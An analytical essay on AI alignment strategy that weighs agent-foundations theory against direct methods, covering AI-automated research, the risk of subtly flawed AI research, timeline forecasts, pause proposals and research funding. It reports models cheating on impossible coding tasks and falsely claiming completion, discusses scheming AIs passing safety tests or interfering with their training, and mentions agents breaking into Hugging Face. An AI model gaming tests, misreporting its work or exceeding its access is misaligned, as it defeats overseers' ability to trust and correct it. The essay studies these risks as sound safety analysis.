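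In *The Agentic Researcher*, Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) leave more to the AI. A person gives it a research question, background material and a list of approaches that have already failed. The AI then plans and runs its own experiments or attempts derivations, and keeps a report that the person reads from time to time. Their longest session ran for more than 20 hours without help. But they warn that the AI may spend too long on an unproductive idea, especially if the plan lacks detail, and that it can't guarantee its ideas are new. Someone who wants a high degree of certainty still has to review the work rigorously.

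In alignment research, AI has done best where it had a score to improve. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers made progress on ten known kinds of bad behaviour, but they had an audit score for each attempt.

Reports from agent foundations are much less encouraging. A researcher, apparently John Wentworth, said in 2026 that his colleague David Lorell tries to give language models tasks about once a day. According to the researcher, the models were useful for finding known facts and writing code, and could occasionally combine a few known facts into a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. They were almost always useless on anything new, producing sentences that sounded relevant but made no sense.

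After the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, someone asked whether the newer models were any better. The answer was that AI had begun to speed up the pair's coding dramatically but was otherwise still mostly a better search engine. In a further reply, someone, probably Lorell, wrote that it was too early to judge and that he was still testing both models, which were definitely better at what their predecessors already did fairly well.

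This is the informal experience of one small team, and other people may be better at getting useful work out of the models. The team also could not have tried the model behind the 722 manuscripts, because OpenAI had not released that model by late November. But their experience fits the other evidence. AI systems do very well at research when a program can check the answer or a test can score it, and nobody has yet shown comparable results on problems where people have to judge the concepts.

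This gap may exist because AI isn't capable enough yet, in which case it could soon close. Carlsmith found the models of early 2025 already better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. Or AI may be weak at this work because developers can't train it well without a reliable way to mark the answers. Carlsmith adds that alignment is a young field with few good examples to learn from and few experts to give feedback. If training is the main problem, progress on Lean proofs won't necessarily carry over to this work.

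### How honest research could mislead people

Bowkis and colleagues argue that even without sabotage, people could be convinced by a large body of AI-produced research and wrongly conclude that a dangerous successor AI is safe. This could happen because some research tasks are hard to judge.

A task is fuzzy if it has no clear standard of success. Deciding whether a photograph contains a bus is fuzzy, but people do it very reliably, so they can easily supervise an AI that does the same. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement is systematically wrong, because training an AI on people's ratings will teach it their mistakes.

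Alignment has many of these tasks because researchers can't safely give a powerful AI the chance to cause serious harm and see what it does. They have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on deliberately flawed models, and then decide what the results imply. Researchers who make AI more capable rarely have this problem, since they can usually measure capability directly.

Other sciences have recovered from bad judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's work of 1905 led them to abandon it. Their error was not dangerous in the meantime. But if people wrongly conclude that a superintelligence is safe, they may deploy it before anyone discovers the mistake.

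Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes in AI research to be harder to find than those in human research. An AI might make an error that no person would think to look for. For example, it might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. People may be unable to follow some of the arguments. AI can also produce so much research that reviewers feel pressure to hurry.

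Training can make this worse by removing the mistakes that people notice. Suppose a set of AI papers contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors but only 10% of the subtle ones. They catch 74 and miss 26. Developers then train the AI on the reviewers' feedback until the next set contains only 10 obvious errors but still 20 subtle ones. At the same rates, reviewers catch 11 and miss 19. The number they find fell by 85%, so the research appears far more reliable, but the number they miss fell by only about a quarter.

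Existing models already exaggerate their success on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible task in 29% of samples. People can now catch many such errors fairly easily, but the errors would be much more dangerous in conceptual research, where nobody can test a result by running code.

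### Ten papers with the same assumption

People can also reach a false conclusion from papers that contain no mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new AI isn't scheming. If all ten rely on the same wrong theory of how AI systems behave, they may all be misleading in the same way.

Suppose, for illustration, that people initially think there is a 20% chance that the new AI is scheming. Each of ten papers reports a test that an honest AI always passes and a scheming one passes half the time, and the new AI passes all ten. If the tests are independent, a scheming AI would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing this, so the probability that the new AI is scheming falls to about 0.02%.

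Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory behind the tests is false, and that a scheming AI would then pass every one of them. After n passes, the odds that the AI is scheming are

¼ × (0.9 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.1).

| Papers reporting a pass | Chance of scheming if the tests are independent | Chance of scheming with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 12% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.5% |
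| 100 | Practically zero | 2.4% |

With ten papers, the true risk is about a hundred times the estimate that ignores the shared assumption. Another ninety papers of the same kind would barely reduce the true risk. A single study that cut the chance of the theory being false from 10% to 1% would help far more, lowering the risk after ten papers to about 0.3%.

This example makes the problem look easier than it is, because it assumes that people know what the papers have in common. In practice, people won't know all the connections. The AIs doing the research may have had the same training, and their human reviewers may have the same biases. The connections can also change. If a new AI learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that had assumed AIs couldn't do this would become unreliable at once.

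People could ask an AI to choose a few key papers so they had less evidence to combine, but then they would have to trust its judgement about which papers mattered.

### Using experiments to learn whom to trust

Carlsmith's plan to automate empirical research first is partly a reply to such worries. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on how AI behaves in subjects where people can't check its answers, and on how to detect dishonesty by looking inside a model. These experiments could give people good reasons to trust an AI's arguments, though he doesn't expect them to make philosophy as easy to check as physics.

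One method is to train an AI on easy problems and see how it does on harder ones. Suppose people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2, but not 3. They train the AI on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some evidence that it will also do well on level 3.

A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that the AI might have learned to give answers that people think are right, instead of answers that are right. These are the same as long as people can judge correctly, so the tests on levels 1 and 2 can't show which the AI has learned. They could differ on level 3, where nobody can mark the answers. Bowkis and colleagues have a similar doubt about training an AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests in the hope that it will learn to design better ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the training may teach the AI nothing useful about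 it.

Carlsmith also finds commercial incentives somewhat reassuring. Companies want AI that can plan a business or look for a cure for cancer, so they have strong reasons to learn how to evaluate work that has no simple score. Another reader doubted that companies would need to learn this. An investor could give an AI $100,000 and promise a reward if it made a billion dollars legally, then spend a year checking for fraud before paying. The investor wouldn't have to understand the AI's strategy. Nobody can safely test a theory about superintelligence by waiting for the outcome, so companies could automate much of the economy without learning how to evaluate this kind of alignment research.

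In a later essay on AI and philosophy, Carlsmith himself suggests that philosophy may be harder to evaluate than other conceptual research, partly because some questions may have no objectively correct answer. People might care a great deal about how an AI applies an idea like "manipulation" to unfamiliar situations, without being able to explain what they want. He would therefore build AIs that reliably avoid obviously dangerous behaviour, use them on work that doesn't depend on such subtle judgements, and then have them help with the rest. But he worries that the question of manipulation can't wait, because an advanced AI could manipulate the people using it for research.

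His order of work is sensible, and the evidence from mathematics and from Chen and colleagues suggests that its early steps are realistic. Even with that order, experiments can't remove the need to judge whether an AI's good record on questions people can check is a reason to trust it about the nature of agency.

### Splitting hard tasks into easier ones

Another reply is to split a question that nobody can judge into smaller ones that people can judge. In debate, for example, two AIs argue about whether a piece of research is correct, and each tries to expose the weakest step in the other's case. A human judge may then need to settle only one step.

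Splitting a question into smaller ones works well if the research is a chain of deductions, since a single bad step invalidates the argument. But Bowkis and colleagues expect some of the smaller questions to remain matters of judgement. One might be how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about a new system. Experts may disagree, and a wrong answer could make the whole assessment wrong. They still think splitting is useful if each part is easier to judge than the original question, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

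Even if people judge each of the ten papers correctly, they also have to work out how the papers depend on one another, and Bowkis and colleagues know of no existing method that handles this well. Carlsmith doubts that splitting up the work can replace expertise entirely. He thinks a large team of untrained people would struggle to evaluate new research in string theory, even if they divided it up and listened to AIs debate it.

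Researchers can test some of these methods now. Bowkis and colleagues propose having non-experts use AI help to judge work that experts can already judge, then comparing the two groups' verdicts. They also propose using finished research that is too recent to have been in a model's training data. MIRI's unpublished work might also be suitable if it never reached the training data. Researchers could give an AI the question MIRI started with and see whether it finds the same definitions or better ones. This would test whether AI can do what MIRI did, but not whether MIRI was right.

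### Whether theory makes checking easier

A theory of agents could reduce how much judgement people need. Suppose there were a proof that a certain kind of training always produces an AI that accepts correction. Developers would need to check the proof, which a program could do, and confirm that their own system met the theorem's assumptions. They would no longer have to weigh hundreds of experiments without knowing how the results are connected. It would also matter much less whether the AI that wrote the proof was honest, or whether a person could have found it.

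Theory could also support the other methods. Bowkis and colleagues say a detailed understanding of how training on one task affects behaviour on another would help people decide when to trust an AI with work they can't check. They want it to come from experiments as well as mathematics.

But a theory's theorems all depend on its definitions, so a bad definition has the same effect as the assumption behind the ten papers. A hundred correct theorems about the wrong idea of "scheming" would be no more reassuring than one. They might be more dangerous than a hundred experiments, because people tend to trust a proof and may forget to check what it is about.

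Researchers can also check definitions, though less conclusively than by proof. Carlsmith describes how philosophers test a definition against unusual cases. For example, someone might define knowledge as justified true belief. A person who looks at a stopped clock at the one moment it shows the right time has a justified true belief about the time, but most people wouldn't call it knowledge. AI systems could search for cases like this, and people could judge each one without understanding how the AI found it. If the AI finds a counterexample, researchers know the definition needs work. If it finds none, they can't tell whether the definition is good or the AI missed something, which is the problem Carlsmith's reader described.

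Checking would therefore be much easier if people settled the main definitions and theorem statements themselves, kept them short, and left the proofs to AI. Checking could be harder than it is for experiments if AI also supplied the definitions, since people would then have to judge unfamiliar concepts with little to compare them to. Whether people can settle the definitions themselves depends on how much good conceptual work they finish before handing the research over to AI, which gives some support to Vladimir Nesov's case for doing that work early.

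It also depends on having enough people who can check the work. Hansen's team took about four weeks to publish the mismatch in the Navier–Stokes proof, on a famous problem that mathematicians all over the world were studying. Agent foundations has far fewer qualified reviewers, as suggested by the 2016 guess of about 20 people for one of MIRI's projects. An AI workforce could produce more theory in a week than a group of that size could read in a year.

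## What short and long timelines imply

The time people have to settle definitions and train reviewers depends on when AI becomes able to do the research and how soon afterwards someone builds a superintelligence. Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive differ by more than twenty years, partly because forecasters are predicting different events.

### Forecasts in late 2026

Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group. Its main milestone is the "Superhuman AI Researcher". In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define this roughly as the point at which an AI company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also forecast the arrival of AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all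 white-collar work.

Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* describes an interview in which Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gives a date for AGI. On the website Metaculus, forecasters predict when "weakly general AI" will pass a set of tests that includes a school mathematics exam and a video game. A harder Metaculus question, about the first general AI system, also requires a robot to assemble a model car. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is not mainly physical.

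| Forecast (2026) | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Hassabis, October | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus, July | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July | First general AI system | October 2032 |
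| Forecasting Research Institute, June | AGI, according to superforecasters | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June | AGI, according to experts | 2050 |

The institute's dates are medians that assume AGI arrives before 2100, which its expert panel thought about 80% likely. They may well be too late. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. Experts did better but still underestimated it, while AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. These results are a reason to move the institute's dates earlier, but 18 months is too short a period to determine by how many years.

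The AI Futures Project changed its forecast sharply in November. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had concentrated on a lower milestone, at which a company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for software. Kokotajlo's median for that was mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) brought the group's dates only slightly closer. Even Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, then gave the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

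The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wrote it after studying research inside the company for eleven weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no significant bottleneck that would stop it from continuing, though people still directed the research. Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, replied that publishing it could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

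In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that such forecasts are badly wrong. Using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, he finds that the research tasks AI can complete are much shorter than benchmarks suggest, and that between June and October their length at OpenAI grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. He blames benchmarks made of tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, which leave out most of the messiness of real work. He used little or no data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, so he and METR could both be right about the companies they studied.

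Naam's objection matters even more for agent foundations than for AI research in general. The broadest milestones in the table would include good conceptual research, but none of the forecasts dates that ability separately. An AI could count as a Superhuman AI Researcher because it is excellent at raising networks' scores, yet still be poor at deciding what "agent" should mean. The handover window for foundational work could then be very short.

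### Powerful AI and superintelligence both soon

If the November forecast is right and a superintelligence follows quickly, people have perhaps a year or two. Nobody expects to complete a theory of agents in that time. Foundational work could still be useful as a starting point for AIs that do research, as Vladimir Nesov argues, but only if people can trust those AIs and give them time to use it.

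Direct methods can at least be ready in time, and they are most useful for whatever developers need before the first handover, such as ways to detect an AI that is cheating on its research. The outlook for both kinds of work is still poor. Lifland and colleagues say companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would put people in an extremely bad position. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but he has seen no plan that would make a superintelligence built that year likely to go well.

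A reader who doubted the bootstrapping plan argued to someone who had funded PIBBSS, a fellowship programme for AI safety researchers, that people can't rely on a weak AGI to solve alignment if much stronger systems follow quickly. The funder agreed that alignment looks much harder in that case, but wasn't sure what research would help most. Possibilities included looking for a method that provably works the first time and doing the same research faster.

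Agent foundations was meant to provide something close to a method that provably works the first time, so a fast takeoff increases the need for the theory. But it also removes the time to develop it, so in this scenario a researcher who can work on either should usually choose direct methods. Anyone able to delay superintelligence can probably do more good that way than through either kind of research. Paul Christiano, whose 2016 argument for direct methods gave them roughly even odds of working, now wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months at the current pace.

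### Research-level AI soon, superintelligence much later

David Manheim, who wrote with Issa Rice about the arguments for agent design, defended mathematical work soon after OpenAI announced its superalignment team in 2023. He pointed out that aligning an early AGI is a different task from aligning a superintelligence. If direct methods work roughly well enough on systems near the human level, regulation, restricted deployment and human oversight might keep those systems in check for a decade or even two. People would need something better by the end of that critical period, because the same measures would not be enough for a system far beyond human abilities.

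On this view, machine-learning techniques make the intermediate period survivable, and agent foundations research is for what comes after. Manheim thought the theory would have some use earlier too, since many machine-learning agendas investigate problems that foundational researchers identified years before. He also noted that people with a talent for mathematics aren't necessarily suited to experiments on neural networks, so having more theorists need not mean fewer experimenters.

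The scenario is less favourable to ordinary human theorising about agent foundations than it seems. If AI can do foundational research for ten years before superintelligence arrives, it will probably have time to repeat most of what people produce now. The 46 days that early human work saved in the time budget would then hardly matter. People most need enough understanding to judge what the AI produces. The PIBBSS funder argued for current work on these grounds, saying that it would help human overseers "ground and evaluate AI output".

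The sceptical reader found this the most persuasive argument for agent foundations, but wanted to know how much of the remaining work needs new concepts and how much only needs people to apply existing ones, and how quickly people's ability to supervise an AI declines as its concepts move beyond their own. Nobody can yet answer either question. If that ability declines slowly, a small community of well-trained theorists could supervise a great deal of AI research, but if it declines quickly, they might lose track within weeks, and years of preparation would have helped very little.

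Manheim was wary of handing the mathematics to AI. He expected a system that could speed up the theory to speed up dangerous capabilities at least as much, so he would consider its arrival a net loss and preferred a pause on more capable language models. His scenario therefore depends on something slowing AI between the two milestones. That could be a technical obstacle, though METR found no sign of one at Anthropic. Naam's data are more compatible with one. If there is no such obstacle, people would have to slow AI deliberately.

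### A long stall and then a different kind of AI

Progress could also slow for many years until someone discovers a new way to build AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's medians allow enough time for this, and Vanessa Kosoy expects multiple decades to pass before AI becomes an existential risk. According to Tom's Guide, even Hassabis, who expects AGI soon, says today's systems still need continuous learning from experience, better memory and more reliable reasoning. His forecast assumes that developers will add these abilities quickly, but the abilities might require a very different design.

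Long timelines are the best case for agent foundations, because researchers would have time and their results are supposed to apply to any design. In the time budget, fifty people would take 19 years to finish the theory without AI labour. If they started now, they would finish around 2045, shortly before the institute's median dates. The figures are only illustrative, but they show that even a small field could finish in time if timelines are that long.

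Some direct work would lose most of its value. A detailed map of the features inside a 2026 language model might be of little help in understanding a system that learns in another way. Other parts would stay useful for longer. For example, people would still have to reward work they can't fully judge. Christiano's reason for studying prosaic AI early was that most alignment proposals depend only weakly on details such as a network's architecture.

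A long stall also makes both kinds of research less urgent, because many more people will probably work on alignment before the danger arrives. Theorists still have a reason to start early if their ideas take a long time to mature and each depends on the last. Most experiments on present models could wait, since the models would still be available to study.

### Whether the dates matter

Manheim wrote his defence partly in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky. He reported that Yudkowsky, once the leading advocate of agent foundations, had come to think timelines were too short for it to have a significant impact. Yudkowsky's own statement from late 2021 applies to direct methods as much as to theory. He considered the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way out "through hard work alone".

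Manheim called the conclusion about timelines premature. People who say alignment needs a full technical solution within a few years are assuming that governments will do nothing to lengthen the time available. He also thought that short timelines make every approach less likely to succeed. Someone who wants to abandon agent foundations therefore has to show that the same researchers would do more good elsewhere, not just that agent foundations would probably fail. He did not want to neglect work that is critical in the coming decade, but he expected theory to keep clarifying problems and informing other research in the meantime.

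John Wentworth disputes the assumption that foundational work takes a long time to become useful. Someone had suggested to him that defining agency was a good example of research with a large but distant benefit, and compared it to developing self-driving cars. A company that wants an impressive demonstration soon can use detailed maps, special road markings and rules for awkward cases. To make a car that can drive anywhere, it would have to develop a much more general system, and might have little to show for years.

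Wentworth replied that this was one of his main disagreements. He works on bottlenecks that many approaches share, so he expects each partial solution to make several new strategies possible. If research on agency doesn't help with any such bottleneck, he doubts it is on the right path.

This is a good standard for choosing theoretical questions, but Wentworth hasn't yet shown that his own work meets it. The early benefits remain a prediction until someone uses his account of natural latents to build a better tool for inspecting real networks.

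Timelines also affect Wentworth's plan, because he intended to switch from foundations to building something once AGI seemed 18 to 24 months away. If Lifland and colleagues are right, that point has probably passed. It would fall between now and late 2027 on Hassabis's dates, and in the 2040s on the Forecasting Research Institute's.

The PIBBSS funder thought agent foundations would be most useful in two situations. In the first, a long slump in AI progress leaves time to design highly reliable agents. In the second, developers build aligned research AI, governments impose a moratorium on superintelligence, and the AI works quickly on the theory while people check the results. The sceptical reader replied that if a moratorium came, researchers would have much more time and could start their long projects then. Until then, they should prepare for a crisis that might be close.

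A reader of MIRI's plans argued that work on brain uploading should begin before a moratorium rather than wait for one, and the argument applies to theory too. If a pause is likely to be short or fragile, the field needs trained researchers before it starts, because otherwise it will spend much of the pause training them. This supports keeping a small group of theorists at work even when timelines look short, though not putting most of the field on projects that would take decades.

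### How a pause changes the dates

Forecasters usually estimate when AI would reach some level if developers kept going. Lifland and colleagues, for example, explicitly assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Suppose they are right that a Superhuman AI Researcher is about a year away, but every developer stops for ten years. The timeline would then be about eleven years, which is fairly long, even though the AI would be no harder to build. Alignment researchers could keep working the whole time.

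Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so developers might reach the milestone within a few months of its end instead of a year. Alignment researchers would have ten more years before the milestone but less time to react once AI began to advance again.

The pause's starting point also matters. If it began today, people would do most of the conceptual work and could test direct methods only on existing models. If it began after AI could do foundational research, they would have far more labour but would have to control more dangerous systems. A pause at that point creates the long interval in Manheim's scenario and is close to what the bootstrapping plan needs.

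### MIRI's turn to policy

MIRI announced in January 2024 that it would probably prioritize policy and public communication over research. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them secure from careless or malicious groups. If governments weren't ready for that, MIRI wanted them at least to develop the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project later.

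MIRI gave two reasons for turning to policy. First, it had become less hopeful about finding a technical solution in time, partly because its own engineering-heavy research programme, begun in 2017, had largely failed. Second, the public and politicians had taken the risk of extinction more seriously than it expected. MIRI still thought its policy efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but it considered every other plan it knew of even less promising.

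In an autumn 2023 poll, MIRI's researchers gave a median of nine years until AGI, or about 2032. Two years earlier, Wentworth had guessed ten to fifteen years, or 2031 to 2036, and gave himself a better than even chance of solving alignment by then. Both expected AGI at about the same time but drew opposite conclusions. Much of the disagreement over what short timelines imply is about how long the theory will take and how useful it would be unfinished.

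MIRI's leaders hoped a halt would last long enough for cognitively enhanced humans to take over alignment research. They thought regulators might find this plan easier to manage, because officials would find it hard to tell when a theory of alignment is good enough to allow AI development to resume, while enhancing people seemed to have much lower risks and clearer signs of success. But one reader thought that uploading a human mind was many decades away, and that breeding much smarter people would take a few generations. If so, the plan needs a much longer halt than a plan that relies on AI researchers.

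One person at MIRI disagreed with the new priorities. They accepted a short-term push on policy but thought the institute could contribute most over the longer term through research. They wanted MIRI to use its experience with agent foundations to support safety standards and to make stronger technical arguments to regulators and AI companies. A reader outside MIRI feared that the change would achieve little politically and discourage people from doing technical work.

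### The slowdown proposals of 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that automated AI research might advance capabilities faster than people could understand or control them. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, so that people would have the option of buying time to deal with emerging risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown or say how long one should last.

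In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote that he thought pausing made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from such weak models. He thought they could learn a great deal from current models, so an "extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. He was worried by how quickly AI had begun to speed up its own development, and by OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. He proposed external evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then an international effort, but he did not propose that anyone stop training models.

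Amodei's reason for wanting more time supports working on direct methods. He argues that a pause is useful only once there are good models to study. That does not apply to agent foundations, where a researcher could have used the extra years just as well in 2023.

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, published in July, has a much larger place for theory. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, describes it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The plan is a scenario of what might happen if the United States made consistently good decisions:

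1. The United States and China agree to control the supply of new AI chips, locate nearly all existing ones and move them to data centres that both countries can inspect.
2. In the early 2030s they raise the permitted level of AI together.
3. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the most brilliant people. They keep these AIs in guarded data centres, with AIs from other companies and countries watching them.
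4. The AIs help make themselves trustworthy enough for alignment research, then do an enormous amount of it.
5. In the best case, they replace today's networks with a more mathematical kind of AI that people can prove to be aligned, or at least open to correction.

This plan combines bootstrapping with a moratorium to allow more time for the handover. Astral Codex Ten gives the research about ten years, although in the story people are confident enough to give aligned AI control of nuclear weapons by around 2040. The planners assume China might hide 1.5% of its chips and estimate that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with them. The treaty could also collapse, or better chips and algorithms could make dangerous AI too easy to build in secret, so the planners want to finish within a decade or two.

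*Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* asks whether aligning a superintelligence requires 10 to 30 years of sequential research, and whether Anthropic is prepared for pauses of ten years or more. If alignment does require that much sequential research, a year or two would make little difference unless AI could make the individual steps much faster. Adding more researchers, human or artificial, would not be enough.

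The November forecast also creates a problem for *Plan A*. Lifland and colleagues thought the technology for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to prepare, but they now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. This may be why they want companies to pause first and governments to reach an international agreement afterwards.

### What the calls have achieved so far

On 12 September, the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within a nine-hour span, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists obstacles to slowing down, including competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and opposition from President Trump.

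The calls have led to some voluntary steps. Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomes this but says the companies are not giving evaluators everything they promised, because they also want to protect their intellectual property. The White House accord that six companies signed in September recommends related measures that are not legally binding. The US government also announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China.

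OpenAI paused much of its work on its most capable models in September after one of its safeguards failed. The clearest deliberate delay came on 30 November, when Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Smaller research projects continue during the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), and Anthropic may extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress on security by January.

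Amodei wants Congress to go further. He proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could use a much more capable model for safety work but not to develop its successors. He would also block models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but he has not said where the thresholds should be. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he calls Anthropic's own measures experiments, not permanent commitments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz would like him to say whether he would support a pause that included those states.

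The last two columns of the time budget give a rough estimate of how much of the theory of agents each workforce could complete in these periods.

| Extra time | Where it comes from | 50 people | AI labour worth 5,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Anthropic's waiting period | 0.2% | 3% |
| 6 weeks | Anthropic's training delay | 0.6% | 10% |
| 60–90 days | Amodei's proposed law | About 1% | 14–20% |
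| 1–2 years | Amodei's September essay | 5–10% | 83% to all of it |
| 10 years | *Plan A* | 52% | All of it |

The figures for AI labour apply only if a model can do foundational research, people can trust it, and the company assigns it to that research for the whole period. No company has shown that it has such a model. If one had, the waiting periods would be more valuable than their length suggests, because they would reserve a new model for safety work before the company could use it to build something stronger. Fourteen days would be enough to try the model on a few well-defined problems, but people would probably need much longer to check its answers.

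## How to divide researchers and money between the two

Most people choosing between the two kinds of research control only a small part of the field, such as their own career or a single grant. So they need to know how much one more researcher or grant would add to each, which depends partly on how many people already work on it. They also must decide before anyone knows when powerful AI will arrive.

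### Weighing the scenarios

One way to deal with the uncertainty is to work out an expected weight, W, for each programme. For every scenario, multiply its probability p by the programme's value v in that scenario, then add up the results:

W = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

For illustration, suppose there is a 40% chance that timelines are long. Direct methods have a value of 3 if timelines are short and 1 if they are long, because a long wait gives many other people time to do the same work. Foundations have a value of 0.05 if timelines are short and 0.5 if they are long. The weights are:

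- Direct methods: 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2
- Foundations: 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.23

Turning these weights into shares of the field requires an assumption about how quickly returns diminish. People often assume logarithmic returns, where every doubling of effort adds the same amount. Going from 10 researchers to 20 then helps as much as going from 100 to 200, and the values above measure what one doubling is worth.

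If x people already work on a programme with weight W, the benefit of adding one more is roughly proportional to W/x. People should move to the programme with the higher W/x until the two are equal, which happens when the number of people in each programme is proportional to its weight. Foundations should therefore get 0.23 / (2.2 + 0.23), or about 9.5%, of the effort. If the chance of long timelines is only 10%, the weights are 2.8 and 0.095, and the foundations share falls to about 3.3%.

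| Change to the example | Share for foundations |
|---|---|
| None (40% chance of long timelines) | 9.5% |
| 10% chance of long timelines | 3.3% |
| 80% chance of long timelines | 23% |
| Foundations worth 1 in long timelines, not 0.5 | 16% |
| Foundations worth 0.1 in short timelines, not 0.05 | 11% |
| Foundations worth 0.5 in short timelines, not 0.05 | 19% |
| Direct methods worth 1.5 in short timelines, not 3 | 15% |
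| Direct methods worth 2 in long timelines, not 1 | 8% |

The chance of long timelines matters a lot in this example, mostly because foundations are worth ten times as much if timelines are long. Vladimir Nesov would dispute that tenfold difference, since he thinks AI researchers can make good use of an unfinished theory. If foundations were worth 0.5 in both scenarios, their share would be 19% with a 40% chance of long timelines and still 15% with a 10% chance. Someone who agrees with Nesov can therefore worry much less about timeline forecasts.

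### Where the formula can go wrong

The assumption about returns affects the answer more than most other inputs do. With the weights still at 2.2 and 0.23, the best share for foundations rises to 24% if each doubling of effort adds only half as much as the one before. The share falls to 1% if each doubling adds about 41% more than the last, as it does when results grow with the square root of effort. Nobody has measured which assumption is closest to the truth for either programme.

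Logarithmic returns also guarantee that every programme with any value gets something, because W/x becomes enormous when x is close to zero. We therefore can't use the formula to show that foundations deserve some support, since choosing logarithmic returns already assumes they do.

The assumption fails badly if a theory is worthless until it is complete. In the time budget for finishing the foundations, fifty people would need 19 years. On the same assumptions, twenty people would need 33. If powerful AI arrives in 20 years and only a finished theory helps, those twenty people would achieve nothing, and adding one more would not help. Finishing in time would take about 47 people, so the field should employ at least that many theorists or none.

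This threshold matters less if partial results are useful, as John Wentworth expects, or if AI can finish what people start. But the threshold is a good reason for a funder to ask what a small programme could achieve by itself before giving it a small share of the money.

### When the work should happen

Paul Christiano gave short timelines extra weight because fewer people will have worked on alignment by then. By one count, about 620 people were doing technical work at AI safety organisations in 2025, and their number had been growing by an estimated 21% a year. At that rate there would be roughly 900 in 2027 and 4,200 in 2035. The total work done by each date would grow in about the same proportion, so with logarithmic returns, an extra year of work today would count four to five times as much if AI arrived in 2027 as if it arrived in 2035.

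The comparison has to include all the work people will do before powerful AI arrives. Someone who starts early in a growing field contributes a large share of the work that exists at the time, but may mostly be solving easy problems that others would have solved a year or two later.

The LessWrong post *What considerations influence whether I have more influence* suggests that short and very long timelines are the most neglected, because on timelines in between, AI will be a bigger public issue and many more people will work on safety research.

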